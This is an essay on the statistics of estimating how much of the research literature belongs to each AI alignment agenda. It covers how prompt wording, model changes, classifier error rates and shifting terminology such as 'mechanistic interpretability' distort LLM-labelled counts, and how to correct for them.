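Rewording a prompt can change the labels even when the definition stays the same. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, separated the effect of wording from that of the definition. Three models labelled the same texts for six disputed concepts, such as terrorism and hate speech. Switching between competing definitions changed an average of 2.9% to 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model, while paraphrasing a definition changed 1.4% to 22.2%.

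For every concept and model, changing the definition had 1.8 to 7 times the effect of a paraphrase. This is good evidence that the models used the definitions and didn't just rely on what they already associated with each word. The 61.0% is a special case because it comes from fake news, where the texts were single sentences that often lacked facts the definitions required. Abstracts can have the same problem, so it makes sense to offer an "indeterminate" label, as Mamaev and colleagues did.

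In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging the clauses of a prompt changed the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings, while replacing words with synonyms made little difference.

The format of the task also affects the labels. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs with the same basic definitions. The share labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Much of this variation came from the choice of model, but presenting tweets in groups of six lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points, and asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points. Roytburg and Miller's filter presented papers in groups of eight and asked for confidence scores.

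These effects may be smaller for alignment papers, because it is usually easier to tell whether a paper studies interpretability than whether a tweet is hateful. Deciding whether safety is a paper's main goal or a side note takes more judgement, and Silva's final count depends on that decision.

Trying several prompts reveals more about how reliable a model's labels are than repeating one prompt. Reiter and colleagues found that repeated runs agreed closely even when different designs did not, and that the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their labels matched people's. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 64 prompts and found that the texts whose labels changed were often ones that people also found ambiguous, although this varied by model. Papers whose labels change between prompts are therefore good candidates for a person to read.

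*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) recommends treating labels as a distribution over possible prompt wordings. If five reasonable prompts put an agenda's share of the literature at 4.1%, 4.4%, 4.6%, 5.0% and 5.9%, a study could report the median of 4.6% with the full range, to show how much the result depends on the prompt.

### When the model changes

Changing the model version during a study can create a false trend. Suppose the old version assigns 5.0% of a year's papers to an agenda and the new one assigns 5.6% of the same papers to it. A study that switches versions between two years would show a 12% rise even if the agenda's true share had stayed the same. This problem will affect *The Guardrail*, a website that uses Gemini 3 Flash to sort new arXiv papers every day, whenever it changes models.

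Switching models partway through a corpus is risky. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* switched from Claude Opus 4.6 to the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, which processed about 70% of the papers. If the papers were processed in order of date, some of the differences between years could come from the switch. Processing them in random order would spread the effect across all years.

The model can also change without the researcher noticing. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025), a study of common mistakes in software that uses language models, explains that a name such as "gpt-4o" may come to refer to a newer model, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" always refers to the same one. Recording the exact version helps, but *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that companies may change their hosted models silently.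 Researchers can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and running their own copy.

*OLAF* suggests keeping 50 to 100 items that at least two experts have labelled, and rerunning the model on them whenever the model version, prompt or settings change. A random 100 papers would include too few from small agendas. Scheming and deception, for example, make up 1.5% of the safety papers in the census, so only one or two would be included. The test set needs extra papers from each small agenda, along with similar papers that fall just outside that agenda.

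If the labels change, the safest option is to relabel the papers from every year with the new version. If that costs too much, labelling all the papers from one year with both versions at least shows how large the jump is.

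## How large is the error in an estimated share, and how can it be corrected?

A language model with a good codebook still mislabels some papers, and when an agenda is rare, a few mistakes can change its share a lot. Two numbers describe these mistakes. Sensitivity is the fraction of papers on the agenda that the model labels correctly. The false-positive rate is the fraction of other papers that it wrongly labels as on the agenda. Together they determine the share that a study will observe:

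*observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate*

If a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and an agenda makes up 200 of 10,000 papers, the model finds 180 of the 200 and wrongly adds 196 of the other 9,800. The agenda's share then appears to be 3.76% when it is really 2%. More than half of the papers the model assigns to the agenda don't belong there, even though it labels almost 98% of all papers correctly.

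If the agenda doubles to 400 papers, the model finds 360 of them and wrongly adds 192 others, for an observed share of 5.52%. The doubling looks like 47% growth. False positives add almost the same amount both times, so the rise in percentage points is nearly right, at 1.76 instead of 2, but they also inflate the starting share, which makes the growth rate too low.

False positives raise the observed share and misses lower it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derived the share at which the two cancel out:

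*break-even share = false-positive rate ÷ (false-positive rate + miss rate)*

The miss rate is 1 minus the sensitivity. With a 10% miss rate and a 2% false-positive rate, the break-even share is 2 ÷ (2 + 10), or 16.7%. The model overestimates shares below this level and underestimates those above it, so the choice of denominator can reverse the direction of the error. In the 2026 census, interpretability makes up 1.2% of all papers and 28.2% of safety papers. If those were the true shares, a model with these error rates would report 3.1% and 26.8%. Its false-positive rate would probably be higher among safety papers, because more of them resemble interpretability papers.

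For the smallest agendas, the false-positive rate matters far more than the sensitivity. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) met this problem at Pinterest when estimating how often users see content that breaks the site's rules (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). If the true share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of the items labelled as violations are labelled wrongly. The census found nine control papers among 55,794, and a false-positive rate of one in 5,000 would wrongly add about 11.

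### Working backwards to the true share

If both error rates are known, rearranging the formula gives the true share:

*true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)*

In the example, (3.76 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) gives 2% and (5.52 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) gives 4%, which recovers the doubling. Rogan and Gladen published the correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), because the fraction of people who test positive for a disease is a poor estimate of the fraction who have it. Forman (2005) applied the correction to automatic classifiers, and machine-learning researchers call it adjusted counting.

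The correction fails if the sensitivity equals the false-positive rate, because the labels then carry no information and the denominator is zero. It becomes unstable well before that point, because dividing by the difference between the two rates, known as Youden's J, magnifies any error in the numerator. The error grows by a factor of 1.14 when J is 0.88, as in the example, and by a factor of 5 when J is 0.2. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J before trusting a corrected figure.

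A corrected share below 0% or above 100% is another sign of trouble. If a model labels 1.5% of papers as on an agenda and its estimated false-positive rate is 2%, the corrected share is −0.6%. If the observed share is higher than the model's sensitivity, the corrected share is over 100%. Bristol Vaccine Centre's *single test*, a guide to software for estimating how common a disease is, covers both cases. Cutting the result off at 0% or 100% hides the problem, which is usually that the estimated error rates are wrong or imprecise.

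When an agenda is rare, the most common difficulty is that the error rates are estimated imprecisely. Suppose a person checks 400 papers outside the agenda and finds that the model wrongly included eight of them. The estimated false-positive rate is 2%, but its 95% interval runs from about 1.0% to 3.9%. With an observed share of 3.76%, the corrected share could be anything from zero to about 3.1%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly.

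Lee and colleagues worked out how to divide the checking between papers on and off the agenda to get the narrowest interval. Under their approximate rule, an analyst in the example would check about 11 off-agenda papers for each one on the agenda. An analyst who checks only the papers the model labelled as on the agenda learns how many of those labels are right, but can't calculate either error rate.

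A study can include this uncertainty in its result by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and recalculating the share each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this 10,000 times for a language model that judged whether points made by different reviewers were similar. The model had correctly recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 others, a false-positive rate of 3.2% with an interval from about 1% to 9%. That precision may be adequate for a common category, but the interval is wider than most alignment agendas' share of machine-learning papers.

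### Estimating shares without classifying each paper

Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, estimated the shares of categories directly. Their method starts with hand-labelled documents, which show how often each combination of words occurs within each category. It then finds the mix of categories that best explains how often the same combinations occur in the unlabelled documents:

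*frequency of a word combination = sum over categories of (its frequency within the category × the category's share)*

With one word and two categories, the method reduces to the earlier formula, with the word's presence replacing the model's label. If "circuit" occurs in 30% of interpretability abstracts, 1% of other abstracts and 2.5% of all abstracts from a new year, interpretability's share that year is (2.5 − 1) ÷ (30 − 1), or 5.2%. One word gives only a rough answer, so the method averages the results from many random sets of words.

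The hand-labelled documents can have a different mix of categories from the new ones, which makes the method useful for reusing old labels. But word use within each category has to stay the same. If "circuit" came to appear in 40% of interpretability abstracts, the estimate would rise to 7.0% with no change in the true share. The method also produces no list of papers that a doubtful reader could check for mistakes.

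Researchers have mostly developed such methods for new documents that differ from the labelled ones, because without that difference the share in the labelled sample is already a very good estimate (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023, *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*). For a fixed collection of alignment papers, it is usually better to label a random sample of the collection itself.

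### Correcting the share with a random sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, described a way to combine a small set of reliable labels with a large set of cheap ones. Count a paper as 1 if it is on the agenda and 0 if it isn't. Then

*corrected share = model's share in the whole corpus − average of (model's label − human label) in the checked sample*

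Suppose a model assigns 6.0% of 10,000 papers to an agenda, and a person checks a random 500 of the 10,000. They find 8 false positives and 2 misses, so the model overcounts by 6 papers in 500, or 1.2 percentage points. Subtracting that from 6.0% gives a corrected share of 4.8%.

The 95% margin of error depends mainly on how much the differences between the two sets of labels vary:

*margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ number of papers checked)*

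The differences are 1 for the 8 false positives, −1 for the 2 misses and 0 for the other 490 papers, so their variance is 0.0199 and the margin of error is 1.2 percentage points. This margin applies if the 10,000 papers are the whole corpus. If they are a sample from a larger literature, Angelopoulos and colleagues' full formula adds a term for that sampling, and the margin is 1.3 points.

If 24 of the 500 papers were on the agenda, the person's labels alone would also put the share at 4.8%, but with a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points. The person would have to label about 1,150 papers to reduce the margin to 1.2 points without the model.

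Hand labels can count for more or less in the result. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses a version with an adjustable weight, λ:

*corrected share = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the corpus − model's share in the sample)*

Setting λ to 0 leaves out the model's labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. Any fixed value gives an unbiased estimate, even if the model's labels are badly biased. A well-chosen value gives a margin of error no larger than hand labels alone would give.

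This table compares the margins in percentage points for the 4.8% agenda and for the 2% agenda from the start of this section, with 500 randomly chosen papers checked in each case:

| Method | Agenda with 4.8% | Agenda with 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand labels alone | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| The same with the best λ | 1.1 | 0.9 |

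For the smaller agenda, which makes up 2% of papers, the first two corrections do slightly worse than ignoring the model, because the model's false positives are as common as real papers on the agenda. Adjusting λ fixes this, but the margin of error is still almost half the share. The margins for this agenda are also rough, since a random sample of 500 papers would contain only about ten on it.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction in large samples, and found the same in simulations. Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan and Gladen's correction, because prediction-powered inference requires the checked papers to have the same true share as the corpus. Suppose an analyst checks papers from a year when the agenda's true share is 2%, and reuses the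 result for a year when it is 4%. The model's error rates haven't changed, but its net overcount has fallen from 1.76 percentage points to 1.52. Prediction-powered inference would give 3.8%, while Rogan and Gladen's correction would give exactly 4%. If the corpus is complete and available for sampling, this error is a reason to check new papers each year, and prediction-powered inference is then preferable because it is more precise.

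### Checking more of the papers that matter

A simple random sample spends most of its checks on papers that are obviously unrelated to the agenda. Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, lets the analyst check some kinds of paper more often, provided that every paper has a known chance of selection above zero. Each checked paper then counts in inverse proportion to that chance:

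*corrected label = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) ÷ chance of selection*

For unchecked papers, the corrected label is just the predicted one. The average of all the corrected labels is the share.

In the example with 10,000 papers, the model labelled 600 as on the agenda. The analyst could check 150 of those (one in four) and 235 of the other 9,400 (one in 40). At the same error rates as before, the analyst would find 40 false positives, each representing four papers, and one miss, representing 40. The corrected count is 600 − 160 + 40 = 480, which is again 4.8%. The margin falls to about 0.9 points, even though the analyst checks only 385 papers. However, the result now depends heavily on the single miss, and a second miss would raise the share to 5.2%.

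The full method can also improve the predicted labels before correcting them. It trains another model to predict the human label from the language model's label and other facts, such as a paper's outlet. The method splits the papers into groups and predicts the labels in each group with a model trained on the other groups, so that no model is tested on its own training data. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* lists software for this, including the R package dsl.

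Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 sets of texts, with 100 hand labels for each. On misinformation, the language model was 77.6% accurate, but its raw share was wrong by 9.0 percentage points on average, and the usual 95% interval contained the true share only 0.6% of the time. After correction, the average bias was zero and the interval contained the true share 96.2% of the time. The corrected share had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand labels alone. On toxic language, where the model was only 56.6% accurate, the correction removed a bias of 34.8 points, but the corrected share was barely more precise than an estimate from the hand labels alone. The test used an older model, and a more accurate one would give a larger improvement.

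Corrections can also make real differences harder to detect. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used labels from 18 language models to test 2,361 hypotheses, mostly about differences between groups of texts. Even the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses. Corrections, including Egami and colleagues' method, reduced false discoveries to the intended rate, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. More accurate models should reduce the risk of wrong conclusions, though the kind of task explained more of the variation in that risk than the model's accuracy did.

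None of these methods corrects mistakes in the human labels or gaps in the codebook. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) points out that, when estimating the share of news articles that report a protest, even labelling by hand gives an unbiased share only if the codebook is complete. If the people checking alignment papers disagree about whether a borderline paper counts as scalable oversight, the corrected share is uncertain too. Having two people label the same papers would at least show how often they disagree.

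### Why agreement is not accuracy

Many studies report how often two sets of labels agree instead of estimating error rates. Silva reran samples of 400 and 454 papers through a second model, Gemma 4 26B, and weighted the results to match the whole corpus. The two models agreed on 98% of papers when screening the corpus, but on only 85% when checking whether safety or ethics was a paper's real goal.

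Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If two models each approved 90% of papers at random, they would still agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa (κ) adjusts for this:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Silva's κ was 0.89 for screening but only 0.46 for confirmation. The confirmation κ is low partly because about 77% of the screened papers passed, which made chance agreement high. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement in a way that is less affected by this imbalance, was 0.79.

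The published κ of 0.46 and 85% agreement imply chance agreement of about 72%, which is possible only if the second model confirmed roughly 91% of the papers. Almost all the disagreements must therefore be papers that the second model confirmed and Silva's model dropped. Using the second model would have raised the number of confirmed safety and ethics papers by nearly a fifth. One of the study's authors reviewed 34 of these disagreements and sided with Silva's model in 29, so the lower count is probably closer to what a person would find.

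A high κ doesn't guarantee an accurate share either. Here are two invented models, each labelling 1,000 papers of which 50 are on the agenda:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers missed | 10 | 0 |
| Papers wrongly added | 10 | 20 |
| Agreement with the true labels | 98% | 98% |
| κ | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Measured share (true share 5%) | 5% | 7% |

Model B has the higher κ but overestimates the share by two points, while model A's mistakes cancel out. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes towards homelessness, therefore reports both agreement and the gap between the model's share and the human share.

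A more basic problem with comparing two models is that both can make the same mistake. Silva checked only the cases in which the models disagreed, not a random sample of the papers on which they agreed. The human label matched the study's in 96 of 131 cases (73%), but this is not an accuracy rate for the corpus, because the disagreements are presumably the hardest cases. If both models wrongly rejected 1% of the corpus, the study would have missed 693 papers, nearly a third as many as the 2,182 safety papers it found.

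In the checks, the author disagreed with the study's label in 18 of the 30 screening cases. Each time, the study had kept a paper that the author would have dropped, as expected from a deliberately generous screen. But the screen's sensitivity and false-positive rate can't be calculated without a random sample from both the accepted and the rejected papers, so Silva's shares can't be corrected with the formulas above.

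### What a Wilson interval leaves out

Silva puts Wilson intervals around several percentages. For *x* papers out of *n*, with *p* = *x* ÷ *n* and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval is

*[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z√(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)*

The Wilson interval works better than the simpler *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) when a share is close to zero. Silva, for example, found no safety papers that named Black communities. For 0 of 2,182, the simpler formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 0.18%.

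The interval covers the chance variation from drawing a limited number of papers and assumes that every label is correct. In 2025, Silva's model labelled 1,282 of 20,160 papers as safety, or 6.4%, with a Wilson interval of 6.0% to 6.7%. If the model had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the true share would be about 5.0%, well outside the interval. Those error rates are only illustrative, but they show that labelling error can be much larger than sampling error.

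Silva counted almost every main-track paper at ten conferences, so the share for those conferences has almost no sampling error. The interval makes sense if the papers are treated as a sample of a wider literature, but they weren't drawn from it at random. It also doesn't cover preprints or forum posts.

### Checking each year and outlet separately

Using one set of error rates for different years or outlets can create a false difference. A model may make more false positives on forum posts, for instance, because authors mention many agendas in passing. Suppose its sensitivity is 90% everywhere, but its false-positive rate is 1% for conference papers and 3% for forum posts:

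| | Conferences | Forums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True share | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Observed share | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Corrected with a 2% false-positive rate for both | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Corrected with separate rates | 5.0% | 4.0% |

The agenda is more common at conferences, but the raw labels show the opposite. Correcting both outlets with the average rate makes the false gap slightly larger, because it subtracts the same amount from each share and then divides by J.

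Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, where a language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions. The grader was much better at judging one model's answers than the other's. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong one higher, with high confidence. The grader's J was very low (0.09 for one model), so the distortion was far greater than it would be for a good classifier of papers.

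A change in the false-positive rate can also create an apparent trend over time. If an agenda stays at 2% of the literature but the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2%, the observed share rises from 2.8% to 3.8%, an apparent growth of 35%. This could happen even with the same language model and prompt in both years, if more papers from outside the agenda start to mention it as motivation.

Silva compared the screened papers with the confirmed ones to test whether the generous screen had created the rise in safety research. Both series followed the same shape, which makes that unlikely. The comparison can't rule out an error that grew in both stages, such as a rising tendency to mistake general language-model research for safety research.

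Checking every group separately, with six years, three outlets and 500 papers for each combination, would mean reading 9,000 abstracts. Sampling a larger share of the papers that the model labelled as on the agenda reduces that number, as in Egami and colleagues' method. An analyst could also combine groups with similar error rates, but as Fiedler points out, failing to detect a difference in a small sample is weak evidence that there is none.

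As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues consider a correction necessary once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, which is 0.6% for an agenda measured at 6%. They also treat sudden rises as suspect, relabel the same items, and have experts check those that affect the result most. For a jump in an alignment agenda's share, the equivalent would be to reread that year's newly labelled papers and a random sample from the year before.

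## What happens when a research direction changes its name?

A search for a term measures two things at once: how much work there is on an agenda, and how many researchers use that term for it. Leaving aside unrelated papers,

*papers found = papers on the agenda × fraction that use the term*

Suppose an agenda grows from 100 papers a year to 200, while the fraction using its new name rises from 10% to 80%. A search for the name finds 10 papers a year at first and 160 later, so the agenda appears to grow 16-fold when it has only doubled. A correction that assumes the same sensitivity for every year won't fix this error, because the search's sensitivity has changed.

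### Twenty-three keyword series

The 2026 genealogy of AI safety on LessWrong shows how much the choice of words matters. It includes a list of events and yearly arXiv counts for 23 research directions. For each direction, the author listed synonyms, searched for them in the titles and abstracts of papers in chosen arXiv categories, and counted the papers that matched any of them by submission date. Another search combined safety-specific phrases from across the field and counted each paper once.

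| Year | Combined safety search | Interpretability | Learning from human feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 351 | 69 | 25 |
| 2022 | 427 | 81 | 43 |
| 2023 | 890 | 125 | 275 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 257 | 1,010 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 657 | 1,777 |

The combined count grew almost 11-fold in four years. The author trusts it more than the 23 separate series, because those overlap and adding them up would count many papers more than once. For example, the series on constitutional AI (training a model to follow written principles) falls inside the one on human feedback.

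Dividing one column by another doesn't give a share either, because the counts come from different searches. For human feedback in 2025, the result would be 47% (1,777 / 3,813), but a paper on human feedback that never mentions safety is in the 1,777 and probably not in the 3,813.

The interpretability search originally included the word "interpretability" on its own, which matched papers from all over machine learning. The author removed it and kept narrower terms such as "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoders" (networks that split a model's internal activity into simpler parts) and "probing", which cut the count severalfold. The narrower search matches fewer unrelated papers, but it may exaggerate growth because some of its terms became popular only recently. A search for papers on truthfulness found mostly ordinary language-processing work on factual errors, so the author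 dropped it from the field total.

The searches also widened during the project, from exact phrases to lists of synonyms, and the author attributes much of the apparent jump in the separate series to this. Widening a search raises the count for every year, but it raises recent counts most if the added words are new. For example, the human feedback search includes "DPO" (direct preference optimisation), a training method from 2023, so that term can add papers to 2025 but not to 2021.

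### New names for old work

Agent foundations hardly registers in the genealogy's arXiv counts before 2024 because the term is young, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to this work in 2013, under headings such as decision theory and logical induction. Silva's codebook doesn't depend on the name. By its labels, there were about as many agent foundations papers in 2025 as in 2020, but they had shrunk to a tiny share of safety papers. The same agenda can therefore look new in a keyword chart and nearly gone in a chart of its share of labelled papers.

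The history of "mechanistic interpretability" is better documented. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the term to Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 while he was a researcher at OpenAI. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of a network's internal circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. This approach was new in computer vision, but when Olah's group and others moved to language models, they joined a subject that language-processing researchers had studied since at least 2016. Those researchers already had their own workshop and used probing, which tests what information a model's internal activity contains.

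Many of the older group later adopted the new label. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that they did so partly because it had attracted funding and students. A keyword series would miss these researchers' early papers and pick up their later ones, even if their work hadn't changed. It is unclear how often this happened, though *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the area, says that academia has not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic". To find out, one could follow a fixed group of researchers and record when the label first appears in their abstracts.

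The meaning of the label has also widened. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses:

- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model
- any research that describes a model's internals
- any research by the community that formed around the term
- all interpretability research, especially on language models

Each definition would give a different share, and nobody could apply the third from an abstract alone, because it depends on who wrote the paper. Even specialists classify work in odd ways. For example, activation patching is a technique that copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the area, counted the technique as mechanistic but classed the paper he credited for it as non-mechanistic.

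Some old work has no recognisable alignment vocabulary. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, point out that when early rule-based AI systems did something their developers hadn't intended, people called it a bug. Today they might call the system misaligned. Searching old papers for "bug" wouldn't work, so any keyword count can only begin when the modern vocabulary does.

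### Words with several meanings

Some alignment terms have other meanings in other fields. "Alignment" is also a term in image processing, and "control" in engineering means steering a machine or process. Adding "language model" or "agent" to the search used to exclude most papers from other fields, but those fields now use language models too. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) has "LLM and Agentic Alignment" in its title, but it compares seven systems for matching 452 classical texts with their English translations. *OmniAlign* (2026) matches words and sentences across languages. As more fields adopt language models, these false matches will probably become more common, which would look like growth in alignment research.

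A word can also have two meanings within AI research. LaCroix and colleagues argue that "alignment" suggests moral harmony between AI systems and people, while researchers usually measure something much narrower, such as how well a model learns stated preferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call value alignment an "overloaded" notion. Reward modelling, which trains a model to predict what people prefer, came up in about 10% of the papers they classed as not engaging with the tensions between safety and ethics, 25% of the 59 that tried to connect the two fields, and 38% of the 32 that attacked the other field's approach. Some of those 32 papers questioned whether conflicting human values can be combined into one target. A keyword search can't separate a paper that improves a reward model from one that rejects the idea, so researchers have to specify in the codebook whether criticism of an agenda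 counts as work on it.

Other terms change meaning. "Language model" once usually meant a table of how often short sequences of words occur, and now usually means a system that writes text. "Model organism" meant a fruit fly or a mouse long before safety researchers used it for an AI model with a deliberately added flaw.

### When a method becomes standard practice

The count for learning from human feedback rose 71-fold, from 25 papers to 1,777, because the method became a standard part of training commercial language models. Many of the later papers are about making models more useful or training cheaper, topics that don't require any mention of safety. By contrast, the last entry under reward modelling in the genealogy's list of events is from 2017.

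The count also exaggerates the growth of the method itself, since early papers may not use the current terms. The genealogy traces the method to a 2017 paper on reinforcement learning "from human preferences", whose title contains neither "human feedback" nor "reward model".

Suppose there are 1,000 papers on a method in one year and 2,000 the next, and 300 have a safety aim in each year. A search for the method shows a doubling, while labelling papers by aim shows no change in safety work. Both results are correct, but only the second measures work that researchers intend as safety research. A study could report both counts, since either one alone would hide the difference.

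Absorption also changes the shares of other agendas. A corpus of 1,000 safety papers might include 200 on human feedback and 80 on scalable oversight. If human feedback researchers stop mentioning safety in their papers, a search for safety terms finds only the other 800, and the share on scalable oversight rises from 8% to 10% even though there are still 80 papers on it.

### How each method handles new vocabulary

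| Method | When an agenda gets a new name | When an old word gets a new meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword list | Misses papers until someone adds the name | Counts both meanings |
| Topic model fitted once to all years | May put old and new papers in separate topics | May put both meanings in one topic |
| Topic model refitted each year | Learns the name, but someone must match topics across years | Learns the new meaning, but the topic may keep its old label |
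| Embedding model older than the name | Has to rely on the surrounding words | May place papers too close to the older meaning |
| Language model with a codebook | Can use the written definition | May read the current meaning into older papers |

Dynamic topic models, which let a topic's words change over time, fall between the two kinds in the table. A model fitted only to early years and then applied to later ones also ignores any word outside its original vocabulary, and those words are often the ones that best identify a new line of work. Refitting every year avoids this, but matching topics between years usually depends on shared words, so the matching is least reliable when the vocabulary has just changed.

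Embedding models are also trained at a fixed point in time. SPECTER came out in 2020, the year Olah introduced "mechanistic interpretability". *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes how search systems based on such frozen models get worse as newer text diverges from their training data. The loss may be small, though. *Still Fresh?* (2026) tested search systems on questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building language-model applications, using documents from 2024 and then from 2025. The score of the largest embedding model in its main comparison fell 5%, from 0.503 on the earlier documents to 0.480 on the later ones. The score for ordinary word matching fell 18%, from 0.228 to 0.187. One year of changes to software documentation is a mild test, but the result supports the idea that surrounding words help an embedding model cope with changes that make keyword search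 worse.

Language models also have trouble with new terms. *NewTerm* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tested more than twenty models on words and phrases recently added to dictionaries, and accuracy fell by over 20% when the models didn't understand the new term. Later training data filled only some of the gaps. *NEO-BENCH* (2024) found that models tended to interpret existing words literally when those words had gained new meanings. Current models can handle far more alignment vocabulary than those did, but a term coined last month can still be too recent for them. Defining a term in the codebook largely avoids the problem if the codebook's writer knows the term exists.

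A language model may read the terms in older papers with their present-day meanings. *HALTT* (2026), a study of hateful vocabulary through time, warns that language models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been offensive. Partly for that reason, the project did not rely on a model alone to judge the words. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model tried to reproduce a 1911 thesaurus entry for the right-hand side. The original included words such as "dexter" and "starboard", but the model listed words for manual skill, such as "deftness".

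A model's errors can also vary with a document's date. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, had six language models estimate temperatures from German weather reports written between 1500 and 2000. On a scale from −3 to 3, all six drifted towards warmer estimates for later texts, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. Removing explicit dates from the texts made almost no difference in the four models tested that way. The drift over a decade would be about 0.03 points at most, so the result is no reason to distrust labels for papers from 2016. But alignment vocabulary has changed much faster than descriptions of weather, and measuring the error for alignment papers would require checking some from each period.

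### Following a word through time

Researchers can measure how much a word's meaning has changed. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, trained a separate set of word embeddings for each decade of text, giving each word one list of numbers per decade. Each training run produces its own arbitrary orientation, so they had to rotate the sets to match before comparing them:

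*R = the rotation Q that makes Q × W(t) as close as possible to W(t + 1)*

W(t) contains the embeddings of all the words in decade *t*. After the rotation, the cosine distance between a word's old and new embeddings measures how far the word has moved.

They tested three ways of making the embeddings on 28 known shifts, such as "broadcast" moving from sowing seeds to transmitting signals. With a huge collection of English books, the best method got the direction of every shift right, and 89% of the shifts were statistically significant. With a smaller collection of about 410 million words, the same method got 87.5% of the directions right, and only half were significant.

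Alignment research has far less text than that. At about 200 words per title and abstract, the genealogy's 3,813 papers from 2025 contain roughly 760,000 words, less than a five-hundredth of the smaller collection. An analyst would have to train on much more text, such as all computer science abstracts, or use a pretrained model.

A change in the mix of documents can look like a change in meaning. When Hamilton and colleagues searched for the words whose meanings had changed most in English fiction, "romance" and "cover" came up because some books included advertisements. "Control" might seem to change meaning in an alignment corpus when a study adds forum posts to its conference papers.

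In *Beyond frequency measures*, Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn (2026) compared astrophysics abstracts from 2010 and 2024, and language-processing abstracts from 2010 and 2020, using newer methods based on a model that gives a word a different embedding in each context. Experts then judged which terms had changed meaning. The table shows how many of each measure's 50 top-ranked terms they judged to have changed.

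| Measure | Astrophysics | Language processing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in the term's popularity | 62% | 48% |
| Best embedding measure | 60% | 54% |
| Distance between average embeddings | 28% | 34% |
| All judged terms, for comparison | 27% | 34% |

The simple distance did no better than picking terms at random. The best embedding measure adjusts for how much a term's uses vary, but its results were closely related to growth in popularity, so it partly measured that growth. The experts were also an uncertain standard, since pairs of experts in a follow-up on language-processing terms gave the same label only 56% of the time on average.

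No rule reliably predicts which terms will keep their meaning. Hamilton and colleagues proposed that common words change meaning more slowly and that words with many meanings change faster, but the survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) describes such laws as disputed. *Mapping the changing structure of science through diachronic periodical embeddings* (2025) notes that newer embedding methods don't necessarily detect changes in meaning better than older ones. In a study of alignment agendas, these methods are most useful for choosing which keywords a person should check, since they can't show how many papers an agenda has.

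### Making the years comparable

The simplest remedy is a list of synonyms for each period. An interpretability search could include "probing" for years before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed, and ignore "model organisms" in years when it only referred to animals. The list should come from old papers, because researchers working from memory will mostly think of terms still in use. Changing the list between years can itself cause a jump in the measured share, so it helps to run the old and new lists on the year of the change and report the difference.

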